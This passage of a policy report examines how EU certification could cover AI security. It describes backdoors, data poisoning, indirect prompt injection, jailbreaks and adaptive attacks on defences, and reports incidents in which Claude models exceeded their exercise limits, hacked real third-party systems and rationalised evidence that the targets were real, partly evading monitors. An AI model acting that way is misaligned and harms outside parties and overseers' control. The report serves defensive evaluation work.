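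Laboratories would also get more business from additional schemes, so their support for the reform would be weak evidence that buyers need it. Those running a feasibility study should ask buyers separately whether they would use the certificate.

### Where the bill stands

The Council and the Parliament must both agree to the proposal. In the Council, Cyprus led the negotiations in the first half of 2026 and planned 15 working-party meetings on it. Twenty member states sent written comments on certification. In May, Tar (2026) reported in *EU cybersecurity rules compromise expected in early June* that Cyprus would present a compromise text on ENISA and the certification rules before Ireland took over in July.

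By June, governments were still some way from agreeing a general approach, the common position with which the Council enters negotiations with the Parliament. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 9 June 2026* (2026) lists a general approach on the European business wallet, a digital identity tool for companies, among the Cypriot presidency's results, but records only "progress" on the cybersecurity package. The Council does not appear to have adopted a general approach on the package by early December. The shift from risky countries to risky companies, which Kitson reported on 3 December, removes one obstacle, but it concerns suppliers, not the procedures for making schemes.

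The Parliament's industry committee is responsible for the bill. Its rapporteur, who drafts the committee's position and leads the negotiations, is Markéta Gregorová, a member of the Czech Pirate Party who sits with the Greens. She wants stronger certification and a larger operational role for ENISA, according to *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says* (Tar, 2026). She also supports involving member states more in identifying high-risk suppliers, which should make an agreement with the Council easier.

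Under a provisional timetable from April, the committee would vote in January 2027 and the whole Parliament in March (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*). Parliament and the Council would then have to negotiate a common text, so the new law is unlikely to enter into force before the second half of 2027. Until then, ENISA has to continue its work on identity wallets and managed security services under the current procedure.

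The new procedure will probably also come too late for the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. If ENISA started a scheme under the new rules in September 2027 and met the 12-month target, it would have a candidate scheme in September 2028. The Commission would still have to turn it into law, and laboratories would need time to prepare. Manufacturers that want to show compliance with a certificate from the first day will therefore have to rely mainly on EUCC.

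## Which properties of an AI system count as security

EUCC evaluators test whether a product's security functions withstand attack. An AI system can also fail when nobody is attacking it, for example by misreading an unusual photograph or giving bad medical advice. Anyone certifying an AI system's security first has to decide which failures count as security failures.

The most workable definition of security is protection against anyone who deliberately tries to steal, manipulate, misuse or disable the system. This fits existing practice, because a Common Criteria evaluation already assumes an attacker of a certain strength.

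### Security and its neighbours

Suppose a hospital uses one AI system to look for tumours in X-ray images and another to manage appointments.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The system withstands deliberate attacks | A fraudster alters an image so that the system reports a tumour |
| Reliability (the AI Act calls it robustness) | It keeps working despite errors and changing conditions | Its accuracy drops after the hospital buys a new X-ray machine |
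| Safety | It does not cause unacceptable harm | Doctors send a patient home because the system missed a tumour |
| Fairness | It does not put groups of people at an unjustified disadvantage | It misses more tumours in women than in men |
| Alignment | It pursues the goals its developers and users intend | Told to shorten the waiting list, the appointment system deletes difficult cases |

One failure can belong in several rows. A missed tumour is a safety problem whatever caused it, but it is a security problem only if someone tampered with the system or the image. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of rules for AI agents, concludes that the source of the risk, not the wording of a rule, determines whether the rule is a safety or security requirement. "Never delete patient files" is a safety requirement if the hospital wants to prevent mistakes by the system, and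 a security requirement if it wants to stop an intruder from giving the system orders. The same technical control may meet both requirements.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also separates accidental from intentional harm. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) finds this too simple. It argues that safety concerns the whole system, including its users and their foreseeable misuse, and that safety work can stop once society tolerates the remaining risk. In its account, security enforces boundaries that an owner has drawn, often around a single component, and security work never ends because attackers adapt. This fits EUCC well, because the vendor draws the boundary in its security target and new attacks can lower old ratings. Intent is still the more practical test for writing a scheme, but the objection matters because a system can resist every assumed attacker and still endanger its users.

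Improving security can also make a system worse in other ways. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues note in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that a model optimised to resist manipulated inputs may become less accurate and less fair. A hospital that chose a system to detect tumours by its security rating alone could therefore miss more of them.

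EU law is inconsistent about whether cybersecurity covers accidents as well as attacks. According to Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the AI Act treats problems with accidental causes as a matter of robustness and those with deliberate causes as a matter of cybersecurity, while the Cybersecurity Act's definition of cybersecurity includes both. They expect this to cause ambiguity, because the AI Act accepts certificates issued under the broader definition. An ENISA report written when the AI Act was still a draft went further and counted the general trustworthiness of AI as part of cybersecurity (summarised in AI Standards Hub, 2026). A certification scheme for AI could avoid much of the confusion by stating whether each requirement addresses attacks, accidents or both.

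### The parts an attacker can reach

An AI model learns from examples, called training data. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to an input. Ordinary software runs the model on a server or device. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own and can use tools such as a browser or an email account.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard that treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, contains requirements for all these parts.

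| Part | What an attacker might do | Examples of ETSI's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Insert misleading examples or copy confidential records | Document where public data came from, and restrict access to sensitive data |
| Weights | Copy the model or replace it with a manipulated one | Protect confidential weights, and publish digital fingerprints that let recipients check the files |
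| Software | Break into the server through an ordinary programming error | Control access and provide security updates |
| Inputs and outputs | Send manipulative inputs or deduce secrets from the answers | Check inputs, and limit attacks through the interface, for instance by capping the rate of queries |
| An agent's tools | Misuse its access to email, files or payments | Give the agent only the permissions it needs |

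Evaluators can examine an AI system's software much as they would a firewall's. The model's weights are harder to examine because nobody can read them the way an expert reads source code. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to find vulnerabilities hidden in the weights.

Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision so that it can run on a phone. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after this compression. A certificate for the original model would be no evidence about the compressed version, so the target of evaluation should identify the exact files.

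### The attacks in Article 15(5)

*Article 15*, which the European Commission has published online, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also lists attacks that providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to.

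Security specialists traditionally classify an attack by which of three properties it breaks. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody changes the system or its results without permission, and availability means that the system works when people need it.

Data poisoning manipulates the examples a model learns from. If an email filter learns from users' reports, a spammer could open many accounts and report junk mail as legitimate until the filter lets it through. Such an attack breaks the filter's integrity, or its availability if the filter becomes useless for everyone. Researchers described poisoning attacks on spam filters as early as 2008.

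Model poisoning affects components that a developer adopts from someone else. A bank might build its credit scoring on a free model whose author has hidden a backdoor in it that gives a good score to any application containing a certain phrase. The backdoor breaks integrity, and ordinary accuracy tests would probably not reveal it because the model behaves normally without the phrase. Retraining does not reliably remove it either. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived further training by the new owner and even additional safety training.

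Adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, also break integrity. The best-known ones are images with changes too small for a person to notice, but real attackers often use cruder methods. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used various wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. In another case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent websites could not classify with confidence. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping or blurring images. A certification scheme that required only tests with mathematically optimised inputs would miss attacks like these.

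Confidentiality attacks extract secrets, often through the model's answers. If a model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease, an attacker who can establish that a particular person's record was among them learns that person's diagnosis. This can work because models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones. Other attacks make a language model repeat private details from its training data or reveal information about its weights. Encrypting the stored training data does not prevent these attacks, since the attacker may need only a customer's access to the model.

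The last item, "model flaws", refers to defects rather than attacks, and a flaw does not break any particular property until something triggers it. For example, a credit model might give applicants a far better score than it should whenever they leave one field empty. If the term covered every such error, cybersecurity would include most of robustness, which has its own paragraph in Article 15. The general duty suggests a narrower reading, in which a flaw counts when an outsider can exploit it. The credit model's error is then a security problem if applicants can leave the field blank on purpose, and the attack breaks the integrity of the score.

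The list does not include any attack aimed mainly at availability, such as sending inputs that take a model unusually long to process so that other users have to wait. However, the general duty covers attempts to alter a system's performance.

### Attacks that the list fits poorly

Article 15(5) suits a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, better than an assistant that reads documents and acts on them. Suppose an assistant manages a lawyer's email. A stranger sends a message containing hidden instructions to forward confidential letters, and the assistant follows them. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably distinguish them.

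The message resembles an adversarial example in that it leads the assistant to make a mistake, which is to obey a stranger. A classifier's mistake is a wrong answer, but the assistant may summarise every email correctly and still forward the letters. The damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do, so evaluators have to examine the whole system, including its permissions. Besides exposing the letters (confidentiality), hidden text could make the assistant give false summaries (integrity) or keep it busy with a pointless task (availability).

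The AI Act's definition of data poisoning has a similar gap, because it refers only to training data. Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, and researchers have manipulated answers by adding a single document to such a collection, without changing the training data.

The general duty in Article 15(5) probably covers both attacks, and the list is not exhaustive. A certification scheme should still name them, because vendors have little reason to pay for tests that nobody requires. ETSI already mentions indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software.

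### Five cases at the boundary

#### A sticker on a road sign

Researchers have made image classifiers misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on the signs. If such a sticker makes a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the attacker has manipulated the car's input without touching the car. This is an attack on integrity, and a certificate could cover how well the sign-reading component resists a defined range of altered signs.

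A car has to stop at a stop sign whether snow, dirt, a child's sticker or an attacker has hidden part of it, so its sign classifier should be tested for accidents as well as attacks. The security test is still necessary because an attacker can search for the one pattern that fools the classifier. A component that copes with thousands of snowy signs may still fail against a pattern designed to fool it.

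The certificate would not show that the car is safe, because safety also depends on the car's brakes, its maps and how it handles conflicting sensor readings.

#### Poisoned training data

Developers collect much of their training data from public websites. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content.

A certificate could cover the developer's precautions, such as recording where the data came from and checking that files have not changed since the dataset was published. Common Criteria evaluators already inspect how vendors develop their products, so this would extend their existing work. But the certificate could hardly guarantee that the data is clean, because poisoned examples may be very difficult to detect in a large collection, according to Vassilev and colleagues. ETSI expects developers to discover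 them only after training, if at all.

People disagree about who counts as an attacker. Some artists protect their work with tools that alter images to disrupt the training of AI models. A developer would call this poisoning, but the artist would call it a defence against unauthorised copying. Evaluators don't need to settle this disagreement, because the model has to withstand the altered images either way. They also cannot always tell sabotage from carelessness, since a wrong label looks the same whether someone added it deliberately or by mistake. Limiting the checks to deliberate poisoning would therefore make little sense, even though the AI Act treats accidental errors as a matter of robustness.

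#### Stolen weights

An intruder who copies a model's weights from the developer's server clearly breaches confidentiality. The thief can run the model without paying for it and retrain it to remove its restrictions. Nolte and colleagues count the theft of weights as a cybersecurity matter. Certifiers could assess the defences against it using largely established methods, such as checking access controls and attempting to break in.

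The AI Act is less clear about model theft. Its general duty concerns attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but a stolen model still works as before for its rightful users. Theft seems to fall under Article 15(5) mainly because that provision lists confidentiality attacks.

Developers who publish their model weights would object to a general requirement to keep weights secret. ETSI requires protection only where the weights could be confidential, and a security target should likewise state whether the weights are confidential.

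A harder case is a customer who asks a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to build an imitation. The developer may regard this as theft, but no file has left the server, and each question may look legitimate by itself. A certificate could cover query limits and the detection of suspicious patterns, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get around such measures.

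#### A chatbot talked into forbidden content

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has tried to block, for example by asking it to play a character without rules. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes safety evaluations, which count how often a system gives a forbidden answer to a plain request, from jailbreak evaluations, which measure how much worse the system behaves when testers disguise the same request.

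Suppose a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to 2 of 100 plain requests, and to 30 when the same requests are disguised. The first 2 are safety failures, because nobody had to defeat any protection. The increase of 28 indicates how easily an attacker can get past the safeguard, and a security certificate could cover this property.

Some security specialists would disagree, because the user has not stolen or damaged anything. The user is also an authorised customer, so the AI Act's phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits badly. Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, so Article 15 would not apply to them anyway. Vassilev and colleagues handle such cases by adding misuse as a fourth category alongside availability, integrity and privacy. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity because they exploit vulnerabilities to bypass restrictions. *The Conscience Fallacy* also classes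 the enforcement of a developer's limits as security, but does so as a criticism, because enforcing those limits does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

That criticism matters for certification because a chatbot with no forbidden topics cannot be jailbroken, so its vendor could pass the test without doing anything. The firewall vendor gained a similar advantage by leaving its web page out of the security target. A scheme would therefore need a common minimum list of forbidden content, much like a protection profile. A laboratory can test whether a chatbot produces anything on the list, but it has no special competence to decide what belongs there.

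#### An intrusion without an attacker

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examines four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find a secret on a target machine. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Their instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

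Nobody had hacked the models or asked them to attack these outsiders. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had treated three of the incidents as closer to operational failures. The later assessment also found two alignment problems, recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

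If security requires an adversary, this was a failure of alignment and not of Claude's security. The companies whose systems the models entered would hardly accept that, since for them it was an intrusion like any other. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would probably disagree too, because its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) counts a model that nobody has tampered with as a security risk if it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability by pursuing misaligned objectives.

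Much of this disagreement disappears if evaluators assess the model and its environment separately. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating models as untrusted components. Evaluators could then test whether the model, acting as an attacker, can leave its environment or exceed its permissions. A certificate could cover this containment, including the network isolation that failed here. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

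Containment is less useful for an agent that needs broad access to do its work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately connected it. Monitoring can help in such cases, but it also has weaknesses. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its own incidents. Other monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

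A security certificate should not guarantee the model's own conduct. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, and its pre-release tests had not indicated that Mythos 5 might behave this way.

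## How an evaluator could test the security of an AI system

An image classifier is one of the easier AI systems to evaluate, because it only sorts pictures into categories and cannot send emails or delete files. ENISA's *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (2024), a presentation on how certification could work for AI, gives the example of a private clinic that buys access to a cloud platform and trains a classifier there on patients' X-rays, age, gender and body mass. The classifier detects osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, and the clinic sells it to other clinics.

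A fraudster could plausibly alter an X-ray of healthy bones so that the tool reports osteoporosis and an insurer pays for treatment. To certify that the tool resists this fraud, an evaluator could follow the same steps as for a chip, but each step is harder.

### What belongs to the target of evaluation

The narrowest target is the file containing the model's weights. A laboratory could attack this file on its own computers, but it would learn little about the fraud. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a successful attack on a model does not always compromise the larger system, and that an attacker can also cause a failure by manipulating the workflow around the model. For example, a doctor who looks at every X-ray might notice an altered image that fooled the tool. If the fraudster instead submitted a genuine X-ray of somebody who has osteoporosis,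 the model would classify it correctly and the fraud would still succeed.

A useful target therefore includes the software that receives the images and checks where they came from, for instance by verifying a digital signature from the X-ray machine. It also includes the program that resizes the images, the exact weights and the threshold at which the tool reports the disease. Lowering that threshold from 50% to 40% would change some diagnoses even if the weights stayed the same.

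It is harder to decide how the evaluation should cover the cloud platform. An intruder there could have altered the training data or the model before the clinic downloaded it, but the clinic does not control the platform and cannot give evaluators access to it. Chip evaluators solve this problem by relying on a component's own certificate. ENISA's presentation lists EUCS, the cloud scheme, as an option for the platform, but EUCS is still a draft. The evaluator can study the platform's contract and audit reports, or the security target can include the assumption that the platform is secure, in which case the certificate would not cover an intrusion there.

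Developers often start from a model someone else has trained. ETSI's baseline standard for AI security requires them to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Re-running them should expose ordinary weaknesses, but probably not a hidden backdoor.

### A claim that a laboratory can test

An evaluator can check a chip's digital signatures because a standard defines which signatures are valid for a given message and key. Nobody can write such a specification for detecting osteoporosis in X-rays. The evaluator knows the right answer only for images that doctors have labelled, and doctors sometimes disagree. Patel regards the content of security requirements for classifiers as an open problem. Evaluators usually work through a list of claimed functions, but nobody can list a classifier's learned behaviour.

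The evaluator can partly avoid this problem by claiming only that attackers cannot change answers that were right to begin with. For the X-ray tool, the claim could read:

> An attacker with enhanced-basic attack potential who alters a hip X-ray by less than a stated amount can make the tool report osteoporosis in at most 1% of cases. This claim covers X-rays that come from supported machines and that the tool correctly classifies as healthy before the alteration.

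This claim covers security but not accuracy. A tool that misdiagnosed a third of all patients could still satisfy it, so buyers would also need accuracy figures.

The limit on alterations is necessary because an attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture with one of a diseased hip. The right limit depends on how clinics use the tool. If a doctor looks at every image, the evaluator can reasonably test only changes a doctor would overlook. If nobody looks, a strict limit would exclude the crude changes a fraudster would probably try first. A vendor could abuse the choice of limit, much as the firewall vendor abused the security target by leaving its web page out.

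The 1% departs from Common Criteria, under which a product fails if even one attack within the assumed attack potential succeeds. Hardly any image classifier could pass under that rule, because some images are always close to the boundary between two answers and a tiny change can push them across it. Somebody therefore has to decide how many successful attacks are acceptable, and the number depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

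### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A laboratory would probably begin with simple alterations to the image, such as cropping and blurring, then use programs that search for small changes that produce a different diagnosis. The laboratory should have access to the model's weights, even though a fraudster usually sees only the diagnosis. Access to the weights saves time, as open samples do in chip evaluations.

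The clinic may have added a defence, such as a filter that rejects suspicious images. If the laboratory tries only well-known attacks, it may learn only that the filter recognises those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, meant to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections, against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning (in which a program improves through trial and error) and an online competition with more than 500 participants. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

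Two of the defences were Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text for the model, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The human participants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

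These percentages do not predict how often criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation and gave the attackers a lot of computing power, whereas a commercial service can combine several defences and block suspicious accounts. The results concern language models, but defences for image classifiers have long had the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues note that variants of simple, known attacks have regularly broken image defences published at leading conferences.

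Test results also depend on the tester's tools. *AVISE* (2026), a framework for testing AI security, includes an experiment with a jailbreak called Red Queen. Human reviewers read the logs and found that 7% of the attacks produced harmful answers. When a second language model helped carry out the attack, the figure rose to 47%. A certificate that reported only "resistant to Red Queen" could therefore reflect very different levels of resistance.

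Chip laboratories also differ in skill, but European authorities can question their staff about established attack methods. For AI, an authority could give every laboratory the same set of deliberately weakened classifiers and authorise only the laboratories that break them. This would at least identify laboratories that find no vulnerabilities because their attacks are weak.

### Scoring an attack on a classifier

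Suppose the laboratory finds two attacks that exceed the 1% limit. One requires the model's weights, which only a few employees of the clinic can access. In the other, the attacker trains an imitation of the tool on public X-rays and uses it to prepare images that also fool the real tool. The general Common Criteria table could give these points:

| Factor | Attack with the weights | Attack through an imitation |
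|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (up to a week) | 4 (up to a month) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 6 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the product | 11 (known to only a few individuals) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 0 (unlimited) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| **Total** | **18** | **10** |

The attack that uses the weights scores 18 points, which means it requires moderate attack potential. The tool could therefore still meet AVA_VAN.3, the lowest grade for level high. But the attack through an imitation requires only enhanced-basic potential, which rules out AVA_VAN.3 and limits the tool to level substantial at best, however well the clinic guards the weights.

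The score would fall to zero if someone published a program that automated the second attack, because a layman without special equipment could then carry it out within a day.

The table also has no row for how often an attack works. If an attack succeeds on 2% of images, a fraudster with one attempt will probably fail. With 50 different images, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, if the attempts are independent. The claim should also state how many attempts the tool allows before it locks the account.

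Evaluators cannot simply copy success rates from research into this scoring system, because attack potential measures the effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it took. A laboratory would have to record the time, staff and hardware used for each successful attack.

### What zero successes in 1,000 trials can show

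Before testing, the laboratory has to define what counts as a successful attack and when it will stop. An ETSI report, apparently *Security Testing of AI* (2024), covers both. According to the summary in KIOS's *certification and evaluation*, a list of AI standards, a "test oracle" determines whether a test has passed or failed, and "test adequacy criteria" can determine when to stop. Without a fixed stopping rule, a laboratory could keep testing after a bad start until the average looked acceptable. For X-rays, the test oracle may have to include a doctor, because a large alteration can change what the picture actually shows, in which case osteoporosis might be the right answer.

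Suppose the laboratory makes 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability p of success, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The laboratory can therefore report a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%. If the true success rate were higher, a test with no successful attacks would happen less than one time in 20. A tool that attackers can fool once in 1,000 attempts still has a 37% chance of getting through such a test with no successful attacks. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts.

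The attempts also have to be independent. If the laboratory takes X-rays of 100 patients and alters each in ten similar ways, the ten versions of an X-ray may all succeed or fail together. In that case, the laboratory has only 100 independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 3%.

Most importantly, the bound holds only for attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. A fraudster looks for an attack that works instead of choosing one at random. A defence could therefore show a 1% attack success rate in one test and more than 95% in another, without any statistical error, because the two tests measured different kinds of attack.

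In a better test, the evaluator runs a strong, adapted search on each of 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays and counts how many searches succeed. The bound then applies to that search program on similar images, but not to a more effective program written later.

An evaluator can use the same statistics to decide whether the tool passes. With a limit of 1% and 1,000 searches, four successes give an upper bound of about 0.9%, so the tool passes. With five, the bound is just over 1% and the tool fails, although the observed rate is only 0.5%. A clinic that disagrees with the result could pay for a larger test, but the laboratory should agree to that option before anyone sees the first results.

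### Mathematical guarantees

Testing always leaves some alterations untried. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that checking all of them exactly is computationally intractable for modern neural networks, because the possible alterations form a continuous space with very many dimensions. Some methods can still guarantee that no alteration below a certain size will change the answer.

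#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for each pixel. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most frequent answer, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that the final answer stays the same for every alteration smaller than

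R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal distribution. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values are about 2.33 and −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula works because altering an image by a distance r moves its cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. Two clouds with nearby centres largely overlap, so most copies keep their answer. In the worst case, the boundary between the two answers is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. The probability of answer A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and the probability of answer B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The answer can change only once these probabilities are equal, so setting them equal and solving for r gives the formula. In the example, an alteration of 1.16 moves the cloud by 2.33 standard deviations, which reduces the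 probability of A from 99% to 50%.

#### What the radius covers

R is a distance between images. To calculate it, an evaluator squares the change in every pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. If black is 0 and white is 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1, which is within the radius of 1.16. Turning two pixels is a change of √2, or about 1.41, which is outside it. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels can alter each pixel by only about 0.005, roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 shades.

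The guarantee covers every alteration within the radius, including those that nobody has thought of yet. It does not cover a visible patch of 10 × 10 pixels turned from black to white, which has size 10, and it usually does not cover a rotated or cropped image. It also does not cover attacks that leave the image unaltered, such as poisoning the training data, stealing the weights, entering a false age or submitting another patient's X-ray. It guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a wrong diagnosis can also have a large radius.

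The laboratory also has to estimate p_A by sampling. If the system answers "healthy" for all 1,000 noisy copies, the calculation from the previous section gives a 95% lower bound of 99.7% for p_A. With σ = 0.5, the radius is then about 1.37. Using 10,000 copies would increase it only to about 1.72. The statistical assumptions hold because the laboratory draws the noise at random, and the theorem extends the result to attackers who choose their alterations deliberately. At 95% confidence, however, up to about 50 of 1,000 such guarantees could be wrong, so a laboratory that certifies many images should use a much higher confidence level.

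*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) warns that the repeated classifications may take too much computing time to be practical for large networks, and that the guarantee covers only the smoothed system, not the original model. If the clinic switched the smoothing off to get faster diagnoses, the guarantee would no longer apply. The target of evaluation therefore has to include the smoothing and its settings.

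Noise can also hide what the doctor is looking for. With σ = 0.5, the typical noise is half the difference between black and white, which could easily hide subtle signs of bone loss. Less noise preserves these signs but reduces the radius. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) proposes adding different amounts of noise to different pixels, since some matter more to the classification.

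#### Guarantees without random noise

Another approach limits how quickly a model's output can change as its input changes. A two-way classifier, for example, might give an image x a score f(x) whose sign determines the answer. If the score can change by at most K for each unit of distance from x, the answer stays the same for every image less than |f(x)|/K away. This guarantee does not rely on sampling, so it has no statistical error.

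A useful value for K is hard to find. Multiplying the limits of all the layers in a network gives a valid upper bound, but it can be far too high. With 20 layers and a limit of 1.5 for each, K would be about 3,300, and an image with a score of 0.8 would have a guaranteed radius of only 0.0002. Researchers therefore design networks in which each layer has a limit of 1, so the product is also 1.

Most such networks used to have 32 million parameters or fewer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the method to between one and two billion. On ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, it improved certified robust accuracy by up to 8% over earlier models of this type at a radius of 1. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly and with a guarantee for a given radius. This is progress, because earlier attempts had gained little from larger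 models, but a radius of 1 still means very small changes.

An evaluator can use guarantees and attacks together to narrow down a system's true robustness. Guarantees give a lower estimate, and attacks give an upper one that a better attack could reduce. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the two for a system that detects attacks on computer networks. On one dataset, the measured robustness was up to 30 percentage points higher than the guaranteed accuracy. Part of the gap arises because only the measured figure leaves out cases that the system got wrong even without an attack. An evaluator should publish both figures and count errors the same way in each.

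### When the model changes

The clinic will want to retrain its tool as it collects new X-rays. Each retraining changes the weights, so the tool is no longer the version that the evaluators examined. Even retraining that makes the model more accurate would take the tool outside an EUCC certificate, just as a patch would.

ETSI's baseline standard recommends that developers treat major updates as a new version and repeat the security tests, but it does not define "major". The amount of retraining is a poor guide to whether an update is major, since a small change to the weights can alter the model's answers for images close to a decision boundary. Repeating a full evaluation after every update could also take too long. If each evaluation took 30 working days and the clinic retrained its model every month, the evaluations would take 360 working days a year, which is more than a single evaluator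 could manage.

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) offers a partial solution. The organisation translates its requirements into measurable values with fixed thresholds. Software then collects the evidence, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. The method can support self-assessment, assessment by an outside body or certification. The clinic could, for example, run 1,000 stored attacks after each retraining and hold back any version fooled by more than four of them.

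However, stored attacks are the kind of fixed test that Nasr and colleagues found misleading. The developers might also train the model on them, deliberately or not, until it resisted these attacks and few others. A reasonable compromise would be to run the automatic test after every update and have a laboratory develop new attacks at least once a year, and whenever the clinic changes the defence, the type of model or the source of its data. Mathematical guarantees are better suited to frequent updates. A program can recalculate them for the new weights, and no future attack can invalidate the theorem behind them.

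Updates are harder to track if the model runs on another company's cloud service, because the provider may replace the model without the clinic noticing. ETSI recommends that developers offer preview access and interfaces with fixed version numbers. A certificate for such a tool should name the model version and lapse if the provider withdraws that version.

Patel discusses certifying the process that produces new versions and testing only samples of them. This would suit the clinic, but buyers would know from the certificate only that the clinic develops its models carefully, not that the model they use this month has passed a test.

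### What the standards let an assessor check

The most relevant standard for high-risk AI systems, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), is still a draft. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are developing it to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act. It entered public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date. In Germany, the public could comment until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Publication is listed for 12 January 2027, but that date could also slip if the comments require major changes.

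Under the draft, the provider identifies vulnerabilities and threats, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. For each kind of attack in Article 15(5), the draft covers prevention, detection, response, resolution and control (limiting the consequences). The chapter on testing covers what the attacker is assumed to know, the acceptance criteria and the events that should trigger new tests. An assessor could therefore check whether the clinic considered altered X-rays, justified its choice of attacks and met its acceptance criteria.

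The draft also fills a gap in the AI Act by extending the definition of data poisoning to documents that a system retrieves while it is working. But it defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", so the definition excludes a genuine X-ray submitted under the wrong name. The draft doesn't cover conventional cybersecurity, so the assessor would need other standards to check the server that stores the weights.

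The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Yet if a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while the methods are still developing, but two assessors may disagree about the same justification. The draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

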